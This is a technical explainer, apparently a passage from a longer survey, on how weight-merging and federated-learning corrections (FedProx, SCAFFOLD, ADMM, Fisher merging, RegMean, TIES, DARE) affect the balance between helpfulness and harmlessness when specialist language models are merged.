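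The extra term also affects where training ends up, which helps in choosing an exchange rate. Let $d=\sum_j a_jg_j$ be the combined gradient. At the minimum, $g_j\cdot d+b\,a_j$ is the same for every objective. When training stops, $d$ is zero, so all the $a_j$ must be equal. With exact gradients and a single client, FIRM can therefore stop only where joint training with equal weights could also stop, however small $b$ is. Nourzad and colleagues let developers replace the penalty with $\sum_j a_j^2/p_j$, where $p_j$ is the preference for objective $j$. By the same reasoning, the final weights are then proportional to $p_j$. If $b$ is small, though, a model near the Pareto front moves along it very slowly and may not reach that point within a normal training run.

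In the main experiment, eight clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 16 rounds. FIRM scored higher on helpfulness than FedCMOO, in which the server chooses one set of weights for all clients, and similarly on harmlessness. Removing the extra term made two clients' weights diverge and lowered the rewards. With a third reward for conciseness, FIRM raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.65 and harmlessness from 0.09 to 0.13, while FedCMOO reached 0.50 and 0.11. With two clients and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11.

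In a test that comes closer to having clients with different values, half the clients used a different reward model for helpfulness, and the training curves barely changed. This suggests that averaging tolerates two different measures of helpfulness. It doesn't test clients trained toward opposing goals, since all of them used the same harmlessness reward.

Changing the preferences changed the replies. Nourzad and colleagues asked their models whether it is acceptable to shoot someone breaking in. The model that favoured helpfulness answered yes, with warnings, while the one that favoured harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police. The balanced model recommended asking a lawyer or the police, but it also misleadingly said that the user might be legally required to protect their property.

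### Merging checkpoints trained for the same goal

Many training pipelines now merge models between stages, but most combine models trained for the same goal. Apart from noise, the models' gradients roughly vanish at a shared optimum, so there is no conflict to resolve. Merging can cancel random errors, recover forgotten skills or slow over-optimisation, but success at any of these is weak evidence that it can reconcile two different values.

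WARP, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is an early example of repeated merging in RLHF. It trains several copies of a model on the same reward, merges them, moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model, and begins the next iteration from there. During training, each copy's anchor is a running average of its own past weights. The method resembles federated averaging, except that every copy has the same objective.

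*Pangu Embedded* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) merges checkpoints between rounds of distillation, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learns from a teacher's worked solutions. Each round uses new training examples matched to the model's current ability, which risks making it forget earlier material. The team averages several checkpoints from the end of the round, then moves the previous merged model a chosen fraction of the way towards that average. This is the server's update in federated averaging with an outer step size, except that the clients are successive checkpoints of one training run.

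*Trajectory Soup* (2026) merges same-goal branches of mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the merged models averaged 61.39 and 61.52 over a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.11 for the best single branch. In a smaller model whose two branches differed only in the order of their data, merging raised the score from 49.55 to as much as 50.07. These modest gains are the kind one would expect from cancelling noise.

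*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses merging to build a better reference model for iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model writes new replies after each round, a reward model ranks them, and the next round trains on those rankings with the latest model as the reference. Any errors the model has picked up therefore become part of the reference. *TPMM-DPO* instead uses a weighted average of all the checkpoints so far as the reference, with weights learned from preference data.

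In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the helpfulness half of Bai and colleagues' data, with 10% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. Ordinary iterative DPO beat the supervised starting model in 61.5% of comparisons after two rounds, but only 59.7% after three. With an equal-weight average as the reference model, the win rate after three rounds was 63.7%, and with learned weights it was 68.4%. Learned weights also helped when no labels were reversed, raising the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%. When half the labels were reversed, both methods stayed close to 50%.

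An average of past checkpoints lies closer to the starting model than the latest checkpoint does, so it also limits how far the next round moves from the starting model. Fu and Xue kept the strength of the reference penalty fixed, and ordinary iterative DPO with a larger penalty might have gained some of the same benefit. Their experiment covers only helpfulness, but the technique would also work with value specialists. After each merge, a developer could use the merged model as the reference model for both specialists, which would directly limit how far their replies diverge in the next round.

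## Corrections made while the specialists train

Replacing both specialists' reference model after each merge is close to FedProx, an early federated correction that penalises a client for moving away from the latest average. Later methods, such as SCAFFOLD and FedDyn, change the direction in which each client trains. On quadratic losses, FedProx settles nearer to the joint optimum than plain averaging, and the later methods can reach it exactly. Alignment training has techniques that resemble all of these, though some serve a different purpose.

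### A penalty for leaving the latest average

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed FedProx in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*. In a round that starts from merged weights $\bar\theta$, each specialist minimises

$$L_i(\theta)+\frac{\nu}{2}\,\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

where $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the results becomes the anchor for the next round. The penalty limits local movement without anyone having to fix the number of local steps, and it lets a server use the work of devices that stopped early. A large enough $\nu$ also makes a non-convex local loss convex.

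If a specialist's loss has curvature $h$ and it solves its penalised problem exactly, it moves a share $h/(h+\nu)$ of the way to its own optimum, where $\nu$ is the penalty strength. In the $x$ coordinate of the two-weight example, with $\nu=9$, the helpfulness specialist (curvature 1) moves 10% of the way to its optimum at 1, and the harmlessness specialist (curvature 9) moves 50% of the way to its optimum at 0. Their movements cancel at $0.1/(0.1+0.5)=0.167$, compared with 0.5 for plain averaging and 0.1 for the joint optimum.

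| Penalty strength | Settles at | Loss on each value | Distance to the fixed point left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.25 | 0% |
| 1 | (0.36, 0.64) | 0.78 | 30% |
| 9 | (0.17, 0.83) | 0.47 | 70% |
| 81 | (0.11, 0.89) | 0.45 | 94% |

A stronger penalty improves the fixed point but slows progress towards it. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, prove that the error can also occur with non-quadratic losses. FedProx in effect replaces each loss with its Moreau envelope, which is the lowest penalised loss a specialist can reach from a given merged model. The envelope has the same optimum as the original loss but a different curvature. In the example, a penalty of strength 9 turns curvatures of 1 and 9 into 0.9 and 4.5. FedProx therefore weights the specialists 1 to 5 in $x$, but the joint optimum requires 1 to 9.

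Merging more often has much the same effect as adding a penalty. With two unpenalised local steps of size 0.1 between merges, the merged model settles at $(0.16,0.84)$, almost the same place as with a penalty of strength 9. This agrees with Wang's result that the two approaches lie on the same curve of speed against accuracy. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020), which introduced FedNova, likewise finds that FedProx has the same convergence rate as federated averaging when clients take many local steps.

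The penalty can even backfire when local training is short. In Mitra and colleagues' example of two clients taking two local steps each, the final error is

$$\frac{94\,\eta}{3\,[\,6-\eta(5+3\nu)\,]}.$$

For a step size of 0.1, this is 0.57 without a penalty and 0.78 with a penalty of strength 5. The penalty doesn't affect the first step, which starts at the anchor, where the penalty has no slope. At the second step, it shortens both clients' movements but doesn't remove the difference caused by their curvatures, so this difference becomes a larger share of what is left.

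The penalty also makes it harder to tell when training has finished. Wang proves that, with exact local solutions, the merged model's error can exceed the bias bound by as much as $(\mu+\nu)/\mu$ times the distance the model moves in the next round, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature and $\nu$ is the penalty strength. With a penalty of strength 9 in the example, a merged model about to move by only 0.01 could have an error 0.1 above the bias bound.

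Experiments on FedProx have produced conflicting results. Li and colleagues report that it raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over federated averaging in very heterogeneous networks. Some of that gain probably came from keeping the work of slow devices, which federated averaging drops. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on handwritten characters, FedProx was slower than federated averaging in every setting. When each client held different characters and made five passes over its data per round, federated averaging took 428 rounds to reach 50% accuracy, while FedProx hadn't reached it after 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues fixed the penalty at strength 1 and acknowledge that tuning could help. A developer with two specialists in one data centre has no slow devices, so their result is probably more relevant.

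### Frozen and moving anchors

The KL penalty in RLHF looks like FedProx, but its anchor usually stays frozen. Suppose both specialists have a frozen anchor at $x=0.5$ and a penalty of strength 9 on squared distance from it. The helpfulness specialist ends at 0.55 and the harmlessness specialist at 0.25, so their average is 0.40. Joint training with the same penalty would end at 0.357.

Without a penalty, the average misses the joint optimum by 0.40 in $x$. With the frozen anchor, it misses the penalised optimum by only 0.04, because the penalty raises the curvatures from 1 and 9 to 10 and 18, a ratio much closer to 1. But the penalty also moves the optimum from 0.1 to 0.357, so the smaller error is measured against a different target.

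FedProx would also give 0.40 after one round from the same starting point. It would then move the anchor to 0.40, and the next two averages would be 0.33 and 0.28. With a frozen anchor, fully trained specialists return to 0.55 and 0.25 in every round, so the average stays at 0.40.

Whether the shift is a mistake depends on why the anchor is there. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model close to replies on which the reward model is accurate. A developer who wants that protection has chosen the penalised objective, so for them 0.357 is the right answer. FedProx's penalty is only meant to control local training, and ideally it would have no effect on the final model.

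Moving the anchor after every merge gives up the protection. If the specialists train to their optimum under a KL penalty and the developer pools their reply probabilities by geometric mean, the first round gives a model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\bar r/\beta)$, where $\bar r$ is the weighted average of the rewards. Using that model as the next reference adds another $\bar r/\beta$ to the exponent. After $R$ rounds, the model is the same as one round would give with the penalty reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/R$. In the earlier example with three possible replies to the shop owner, the share of partial answers rises from 79% after one round to 96% after two and 99.5% after three, which is an improvement only if the reward models are right.

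A developer can avoid this by using both anchors, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the original reference model and another of strength $\nu$ for leaving the latest merged model $\bar\pi$. Each specialist's best model is then

$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}\;\bar\pi^{\,\nu}\;e^{r_i}\big)^{1/(\beta+\nu)} .$$

Setting the weighted geometric mean of these models equal to $\bar\pi$ gives $\bar\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\bar r/\beta)$. The moving anchor drops out, so the target is the same as with the frozen anchor alone. However, the differences between the specialists' log-probabilities when they merge shrink by a factor of $\beta/(\beta+\nu)$, which should make averaging their weights a better approximation to pooling their replies. Training also takes more rounds, because a share $\nu/(\beta+\nu)$ of the distance to the target in log-probabilities remains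 after each one.

FedProx holds every weight near the anchor, while a KL penalty only limits changes to replies on the prompts in the training batch. A helpfulness specialist trained on ordinary requests can therefore stop refusing hostile ones without increasing its penalty. Computing each specialist's KL penalty on both sets of prompts would prevent much of this, and it requires only the prompts, not the other value's preference labels.

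### SCAFFOLD corrects each specialist's gradient

SCAFFOLD leaves the distance alone and changes the direction of each local step to

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\big[g_i(\theta_i)+c-c_i\big].$$

Here $c_i$ is a stored estimate of specialist $i$'s gradient, and $c$ is the average of these estimates across specialists. Statisticians call such quantities control variates. A specialist can refresh $c_i$ by computing its gradient at the merged model, which takes another pass over the data, or by reusing the average of its gradients from the last round. The second option takes less computation, and Karimireddy and colleagues used it in all their experiments.

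At the joint optimum of the two-weight example, the gradients in $x$ are −0.9 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, so $c$ is zero. The correction adds 0.9 to the helpfulness gradient and subtracts 0.9 from the harmlessness gradient. Both become zero, so the joint optimum is a fixed point for both specialists.

The corrections also sum to zero over the specialists, so they don't change the joint loss. Corrections from a frozen anchor don't sum to zero, because at $x=0.1$ the anchor pulls both specialists towards 0.5 and the two pulls add up.

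With fresh control variates and five local steps of size 0.1, each round cuts the merged model's distance from the joint optimum to about 30% of what it was. Federated averaging converges at the same rate, but to the wrong point. Longer local training can make the corrected method diverge, because each specialist follows an estimate of the joint gradient that goes out of date as the specialist moves. With 12 or more local steps per round, the merged model in the example overshoots the joint optimum by more each time. If the specialists train to convergence, the merged model's distance from the joint optimum grows by 78% per round unless the developer reduces the outer step size.

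Karimireddy and colleagues' theory for quadratic losses suggests taking about $h/\delta$ local steps, where $h$ is the largest curvature and $\delta$ is the largest difference between one specialist's curvature and the average. In the example, this is $9/4$, or about two steps. This ratio doesn't depend on how far apart the specialists' optima are, so specialists with sharply conflicting values can still train locally for many steps if their losses have similar curvature.

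Mitra and colleagues point out that SCAFFOLD can reach the joint optimum and then leave it, because its control variates are out-of-date estimates from the previous round. Their method, FedLin, computes every client's gradient at each new merged model, which requires an extra exchange with the server. Nourzad and colleagues suspect a similar lag in FedCMOO, where clients keep using the server's weights on the two values until the next exchange. Those weights oscillated during training, as though the server kept overcorrecting.

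The evidence for control variates is strongest for simple models. SCAFFOLD needed 152 rounds on the handwriting test that took federated averaging 428. With a two-layer network, its best accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.7% for federated averaging. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data* that correcting a whole deep network brings little benefit. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on clients with different mixes of classes and found that the clients' updates differed most in the final layers. When they corrected only those layers, the model reached the same accuracy in fewer rounds than with existing methods.

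Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict in other layers of a language model. The same measurement would help find those layers. For each layer, it divides the sum of the squared lengths of the specialists' movements by the squared length of their total movement. A high value shows that the movements don't reinforce each other much, but, like the FedExP rule, it doesn't distinguish conflict from unrelated changes.

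Control variates also fix the problem that Adam causes by rescaling each specialist's gradients separately. Each corrected gradient is zero at the joint optimum, so rescaling has no effect there. Sharing one set of scaling factors works too. Sun and Tao tested this on 12 clients with random quadratic losses. When each client used its own scaling, an average of 45% of the initial excess loss remained after 100 rounds. An equal blend of local and shared scaling left 5.9%, and fully shared scaling left essentially none.

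### Mixing in the other value's data

Karimireddy and colleagues describe an ideal update in which each client uses the average of every client's gradient at every local step. SCAFFOLD approximates this update because phones can't communicate that often. A developer who holds both preference datasets can compute it directly, which amounts to joint training.

A milder version is to include some of the other value's data in each specialist's training. *Mixture-Trained Merging*, from the previous section, does this with skills. Suppose the helpfulness specialist trains on 80% helpfulness loss and 20% harmlessness loss, and the harmlessness specialist on the reverse. The two specialists' losses still add up to the same total, so the joint optimum doesn't move. The specialists' optima in $x$ move from 1 and 0 to 0.31 and 0.03. A single merge of the fully trained specialists gives 0.167, which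 is as good as FedProx at strength 9 after many rounds.

The method works because it reduces both causes of the error. Let $m$ be the other value's share of each specialist's training loss. The specialists' gradients at the joint optimum and the differences between their curvatures are both multiplied by $1-2m$. With 20% mixing, each falls to 60% of its original size. For short local training, the error depends on their product, so it falls to about 36%. Only an equal mix removes the error completely, and then both specialists are jointly trained models.

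Adding pretraining data also mixes an outside gradient into each update, but it does not correct client drift. OpenAI added pretraining data when training InstructGPT to limit the damage that RLHF caused on standard language tasks. Every specialist would receive the same additional objective, so the additions wouldn't cancel in the average. Like a frozen anchor, they would make the specialists more alike and shift the target towards the pretraining objective. This can still be worth doing to preserve general skills.

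Once training under SCAFFOLD has settled, every copy is at the joint optimum, so there is no longer a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist. This matters more for values than for phones, because changing the mixing coefficients afterwards has no effect when the copies are identical. Choosing different weights on the values changes $c$, so the developer has to train again, which Rewarded soups avoids.

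Increasing the amount of data mixing gradually reduces the same freedom. With 20% mixing, the specialists in the example are 0.28 apart in $x$ instead of 1, and the developer can choose only among models on the short line between them. Full correction therefore makes most sense for separate teams that have agreed on the weights but can't share their data. A developer who wants to adjust the weights later is probably better off accepting some error or mixing in only a little of the other data.

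### Federated corrections on preference data

*OpenFedLLM* (2024) tests FedProx and SCAFFOLD on a language model trained with DPO. It divides Bai and colleagues' data at random among five clients. In each of 100 rounds, two clients take ten training steps. In the FedProx run, DPO penalizes replies that drift from those of a reference model, which stays frozen throughout, while FedProx penalizes weights that drift from the shared model's, which are updated every round.

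| Training | Harmful questions refused | Chat quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 4.05 |
| One client alone | 31.4% | 4.10 |
| Federated averaging | 39.0% | 4.20 |
| FedProx | 19.2% | 4.12 |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.8% | 4.22 |

The model trained with FedProx refused only slightly more harmful questions than the untrained model. *OpenFedLLM* suggests that FedProx's penalty slowed learning. This is plausible because all five clients drew on the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so there was little drift to correct and the penalty mostly held back useful training. The shared mixture also means that SCAFFOLD's lead over federated averaging can't come from reconciling different values. It may come from reducing the noise of sampling only two clients per round, or from chance. SCAFFOLD and federated averaging had identical scores on a second harmlessness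 test.

*FedLLM-Bench* (2024) finds little difference between the methods in another test of federated preference training. On one measure, federated averaging scored 7.06, FedProx 7.11 and SCAFFOLD 7.01. The survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) describes federated value alignment as underexplored, and that description still fits corrections for value specialists. A useful experiment would run the same methods with one client holding only helpfulness comparisons and another holding only harmlessness comparisons.

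### Copies must agree, but their multipliers may differ

Consensus methods treat merging as a constrained problem. Each specialist has its own weights $\theta_i$, and the aim is to minimise $\sum_i w_iL_i(\theta_i)$ while requiring every $\theta_i$ to equal the merged weights $\bar\theta$. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) enforces the requirement gradually. With equal weights, each round of the version used here has three parts:

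1. Each specialist minimises $L_i(\theta_i)+v_i^\top(\theta_i-\bar\theta)+\frac\nu2\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2$.
2. It updates its multiplier, $v_i\leftarrow v_i+\nu(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$.
3. The server sets $\bar\theta$ to the average of the $\theta_i$ plus the average of the $v_i/\nu$.

The multiplier $v_i$ has one entry for every weight in the model. It adds growing resistance in any direction the specialist keeps pulling away. Without it, the method would be FedProx.

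Suppose the merged model in the two-weight example starts at $x=0.5$ with both multipliers at zero and a penalty of strength 9. In the first round the specialists reach 0.55 and 0.25, as under FedProx. The multipliers become 0.45 and −2.25, and the merged weight becomes 0.30. Over the next three rounds the merged weight falls to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125, halving its distance to the joint optimum each time. FedProx with the same penalty never gets below 0.167.

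The multipliers settle at 0.9 for helpfulness and −0.9 for harmlessness. Each one holds its specialist at the compromise by cancelling the specialist's gradient there, so it equals that gradient with the sign reversed. SCAFFOLD's corrections settle at the same two numbers. The specialists' weights must agree and the multipliers must sum to zero, but the multipliers should differ whenever the values conflict. Forcing them to be equal would make both zero, and the specialists would drift apart again.

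Sun and Tao generalise this point into a consistency principle, under which local training should preserve the global operation that will use its results, whether that is a joint gradient step or an agreement constraint. A correction is worthwhile if it reduces an error that appears in a bound on the final result, or if a controlled test shows that reducing that error improves the result.

Results from FedInit show why agreement between specialists is a poor target on its own. FedInit starts each client at a point displaced from the merged model in proportion to the client's previous drift. In a test on small photographs, displacing clients away from their previous endpoints reduced their final disagreement from 0.855 to 0.760 and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.0%. Displacing them by the same proportion toward those endpoints also reduced disagreement, to 0.815, but lowered accuracy to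 67.5%.

Other consensus methods differ mainly in what they store and send:

- *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (2021) introduces FedDyn, in which each client updates its own regulariser every round so that its local optimum comes to match the joint one. Clients send only their weights, whereas SCAFFOLD also sends gradient information. With every client taking part, the ADMM rounds above are equivalent to FedDyn's.
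- FedSplit stores a separate vector for each client, offset from the merged weights by an amount that settles in proportion to the client's gradient. Pathak and Wainwright prove that its fixed points are joint optima for convex losses. In the example with strength 9, it reaches $x=0.1$ in two rounds, though only because the penalty happens to match the larger curvature.
- Gradient tracking suits networks without a server. Each client keeps an estimate of the average gradient, blends it with its neighbours' estimates, and adds the change in its own gradient since the last step. With suitable blending, the average of the estimates always equals the average of the current gradients.

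Some of these guarantees depend on exact local solutions, which language model specialists never reach. Mitra and colleagues note that FedSplit's guarantee leaves an error that never vanishes if clients solve their local problems only approximately, and that FedSplit diverged in some of their tests. FedLin needs only gradient steps, and Mitra and colleagues prove that on non-convex losses it reaches points where the joint loss is nearly flat. These points may not be optimal, but joint training by gradient descent guarantees no more on such losses.

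Another practical difficulty is that a client's multiplier goes out of date if the client skips several rounds. Sun and Tao describe A-FedPD, which updates an absent client's multiplier as if the client had moved to the average of those that took part. On one image test, this raised accuracy to 81.1%, from 79.4% with FedDyn. It would work badly with two value specialists, because it would assume that an absent harmlessness specialist had moved to wherever the helpfulness specialist went.

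None of the value-merging methods covered earlier keeps multipliers of this kind. They could in principle, although a multiplier for full fine-tuning takes as much memory as another copy of the model. With LoRA, the multiplier would need to cover only the added weights.

### Safe RLHF uses a multiplier for a safety limit

The best-known multiplier in alignment belongs to Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then used both to train one language model. The aim is to maximise the average reward $R$ while keeping the average cost $C$ below a limit $d$:

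$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\theta\;\mathbb E[R]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb E[C]-d\big).$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. A higher $\lambda$ makes training put more weight on safety.

Safe RLHF's algebra resembles ADMM's, but its multiplier enforces a limit on harm in a single model, whereas ADMM's multipliers make several copies of a model agree. In the two-weight example, minimising the helpfulness loss subject to a harmlessness loss of at most 0.45 gives the joint optimum, $(0.1,0.9)$. The safety multiplier there is the number 1, while the consensus multipliers are the vectors $(0.9,0.9)$ and $(-0.9,-0.9)$. Adding a safety limit to one specialist would therefore do nothing by itself to stop its average with another specialist from missing the joint optimum.

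Safe RLHF may still be closer to what a developer wants. Its multiplier $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between reward and cost, and it is the same for every prompt. If the reward and cost models are accurate and training succeeds, the trained model trades off the values consistently across situations. However, the developer chooses a limit on average cost, and the exchange rate follows from that limit. Because the average depends on the training prompts, a training set with more hostile prompts would lead to a different rate.

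Other single-model methods can cause the same confusion. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) proposes COVER, which tracks whether the current updates are improving each objective and raises an objective's weight when this measure falls below a target. The weight acts somewhat like a multiplier, but again there are no copies to bring into agreement. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the change in a model's average cost, relative to its reference model, during DPO. Its correction, which weights the training data, reduced this drift in all four domains tested. Constraint drift differs from client drift, which can occur without any change in average cost, and it can arise even in a model that is never merged.

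### Which corrections have counterparts

The table shows how closely each alignment method matches the federated correction beside it. The example's $x$ values are for the federated correction, and the joint optimum is at 0.1. "Partial" means the alignment method reduces the same error in a different way or under extra conditions. "Absent" means the nearest method serves a different purpose.

| Federated correction | Settles at $x$ | Nearest method in alignment | Counterpart |
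|---|---|---|---|
| Using every client's gradient at every step | 0.10 | Joint training on the weighted sum of losses | Exact |
| Averaging more often (every two steps) | 0.16 | Merging specialists every few steps, as in IterativeRS | Exact |
| FedProx (strength 9) | 0.17 | KL penalty with the reference replaced after each merge | Partial: limits changes to replies, and weakens the original penalty unless a frozen anchor stays too |
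| FedProx (strength 9) | 0.17 | KL penalty with a frozen reference | Partial: brings specialists closer but shifts the target |
| SCAFFOLD and FedLin | 0.10 | Mixing the other value's data into each specialist's training | Partial: exact only with an equal mix |
| SCAFFOLD and FedLin | 0.10 | Mixing in pretraining gradients | Absent: adds the same objective to every specialist |
| ADMM, FedDyn, FedSplit and gradient tracking | 0.10 | Safe RLHF's multiplier | Absent: enforces a safety limit on one model |

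## Corrections made at the moment of merging

A developer who merges finished specialists can't use corrections that act during training, and has only the weights and perhaps a sample of the training data. For fully trained specialists, the weights alone aren't enough to find the joint optimum. Specialists at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ have their joint optimum at $(0.5,0.5)$ if their losses have equal curvature, but at $(0.1,0.9)$ with the curvatures in the two-weight example. A formula that uses only the weights gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Fisher merging and RegMean use data to estimate the missing curvature, but most other methods don't use it.

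### Fisher merging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, set each weight $j$ of the merged model to

$$\theta^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,F_i^{(j)}\,\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i\lambda_i\,F_i^{(j)}} .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the importance the developer gives specialist $i$. The Fisher information $F_i^{(j)}$ measures how strongly that specialist's predictions depend on weight $j$. This is the formula for the joint optimum, with Fisher information in place of curvature and each weight treated separately.

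In the two-weight example, merging with the true curvatures and equal importance therefore gives the joint optimum, $(0.1,0.9)$. Other values of $\lambda$ give the other undominated models, so the developer can still choose after training how much weight to give each value. The formula also fixes dilution, because if a loss is flat in some direction, its Fisher information there is zero and the merge takes the other specialist's change at full strength.

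Treating each weight separately is a serious approximation. Suppose the losses have the same curvatures of 1 and 9, but along the diagonals of the $(x,y)$ plane instead of its axes. Both Hessians have 5s on the diagonal and differ only in their off-diagonal entries, which are −4 for one and 4 for the other. Fisher merging ignores those entries and returns the plain average. Keeping them isn't practical, because the full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries. Estimating the diagonal alone takes about as much computation as training on the same examples.

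### Why reward training makes curvature hard to measure

Matena and Raffel assume that each model is at a peak of its likelihood, where Fisher information equals curvature. They tested the method on classifiers. If a specialist is trained using RLHF with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for diverging from a reference model, its loss is a constant plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the optimal model. The curvature at that optimum is therefore $\beta$ times the Fisher information. A developer would need to multiply each specialist's Fisher information by its own $\beta$. If training stops before the optimum, as it usually does, the curvature also depends on the reward model.

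Fisher merging has a worse problem when a specialist is certain. If a specialist refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise answers, its Fisher information about that choice is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99. So the more firmly harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse weapons requests, the less weight Fisher merging gives that model on those requests. If certainty cut the measured curvature of the harmlessness loss in $x$ by a factor of 25, from 9 to 0.36, the merged model would have $x=0.74$ instead of 0.1 and would mostly answer weapons requests. DPO has the same problem, because a comparison that the specialist gets right with near certainty adds almost nothing to the curvature. The loss becomes steep again farther from the specialist's weights, but a measurement at those weights doesn't detect that.

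*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) finds that, even for ordinary tasks, merges worked better with the "empirical" Fisher than with the true Fisher, which is the better choice in theory. The empirical Fisher uses the recorded labels instead of predictions sampled from the model. It also takes less compute, but in other uses it is known to be a poor substitute for the true Fisher.

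### RegMean

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, RegMean, merges each linear layer by least squares. Let $W_i$ be the layer's weights in specialist $i$, and let the rows of $X_i$ be the inputs that reach the layer when the specialist processes its own training prompts. The merged layer is

$$W=\Big(\sum_iX_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_iX_i^\top X_i\,W_i .$$

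This layer reproduces each specialist's outputs on that specialist's own prompts as closely as possible. The formula is again that for the joint optimum, with $X_i^\top X_i$ as the Hessian. Suppose the helpfulness data contain one weapons request and nine questions like the shop owner's, the harmlessness data contain nine weapons requests and one such question, and each kind of request activates only its own weight. The two matrices then have diagonals of $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$, and RegMean gives $(0.1,0.9)$. If both specialists' layers receive the same inputs, RegMean gives the plain average, as in the earlier result for linear regression.

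RegMean is probably better suited to value specialists than Fisher merging because it needs only prompts, keeps the off-diagonal entries within each layer, and doesn't give a specialist a smaller matrix for being certain. But Jin and colleagues had to multiply the off-diagonal entries by 0.9, and by 0.1 for one model, because the exact formula sometimes produced a broken model.

Its main weakness is that it treats every change in a layer's output as equally important, so a change that rewords an answer can count as much as one that turns a refusal into instructions for a weapon.

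### TIES keeps the larger movement

TIES uses only the weights. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and record the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by a scaling coefficient and add the result to the starting model.

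The first step assumes that small changes are redundant. In support, Yadav and colleagues found that trimming these changes barely affected the average performance of eleven task-specific models. But that average could stay nearly the same even if a model lost a rarely used behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

TIES ignores zeros when averaging, so a change that only one specialist makes survives at full strength instead of being diluted. But TIES can't distinguish a weight that doesn't matter to a specialist's behavior from one that must keep its current value to preserve that behavior. If the starting model already refuses weapons requests, harmlessness training has little to change, so there may be nothing to counteract the helpfulness specialist's changes.

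When two specialists move a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the larger movement. Suppose the two-weight example starts from a fairly good model at $(0.2,0.7)$. The task vectors are $(0.8,0.3)$ for helpfulness and $(-0.2,-0.7)$ for harmlessness. If we skip the trim, since there are only two weights, TIES keeps 0.8 in $x$ and −0.7 in $y$. With a scaling coefficient of 1, the merged model is at $(1,0)$, so it answers weapons requests in full and refuses the shop owner. Its loss on each value is 4.5, compared with 1.25 for the plain average. Any smaller positive coefficient also gives a model worse than the starting one.

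TIES would have chosen the right directions if each specialist had taken only one gradient step. The movements would then be proportional to the gradients, which are larger where a loss is sharper, and their totals would point towards the joint optimum. After full training, the length of a movement shows only how far the specialist had to go. TIES relies on larger movements being more important, which becomes a less reliable assumption as training gets longer.

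### DARE removes changes at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes DARE, which drops each change in a task vector with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The expected output of a linear layer stays the same, and the random errors largely cancel. If 4,096 equal changes contribute to an output, the typical error is about 5% of their total. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same law-of-large-numbers argument to explain why DARE hardly changes a single model's loss, whatever the dataset.

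DARE works only when the weight changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002. Continued pretraining changed them by around 0.03, and DARE failed.

DARE reduces interference only if the interference comes from two specialists changing the same weight. With a drop rate of $p=0.9$, both specialists' changes survive in just 1% of weights. But their effects still add up in the layer's output, so on average the merged layer behaves as it would have without DARE. For a bowl-shaped loss, the added randomness can only raise the expected loss. Yu and colleagues report gains from merging with DARE, including 19.57% on a coding test, but in these examples they compare the merged model with a single specialist, which doesn't isolate DARE's contribution.

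### TSVM and RESM separate directions

Task singular vector merging (TSVM) treats a layer as a matrix, whereas TIES and DARE treat it as a list of unrelated numbers. TSVM uses singular value decomposition to break a specialist's change to a layer into simple rules, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each rule measures the input's component along its input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and adds the result along its output direction. A few rules capture most of the change. Crisostomi explains this by showing that task vectors approximate gradients, which have the same low-rank structure.

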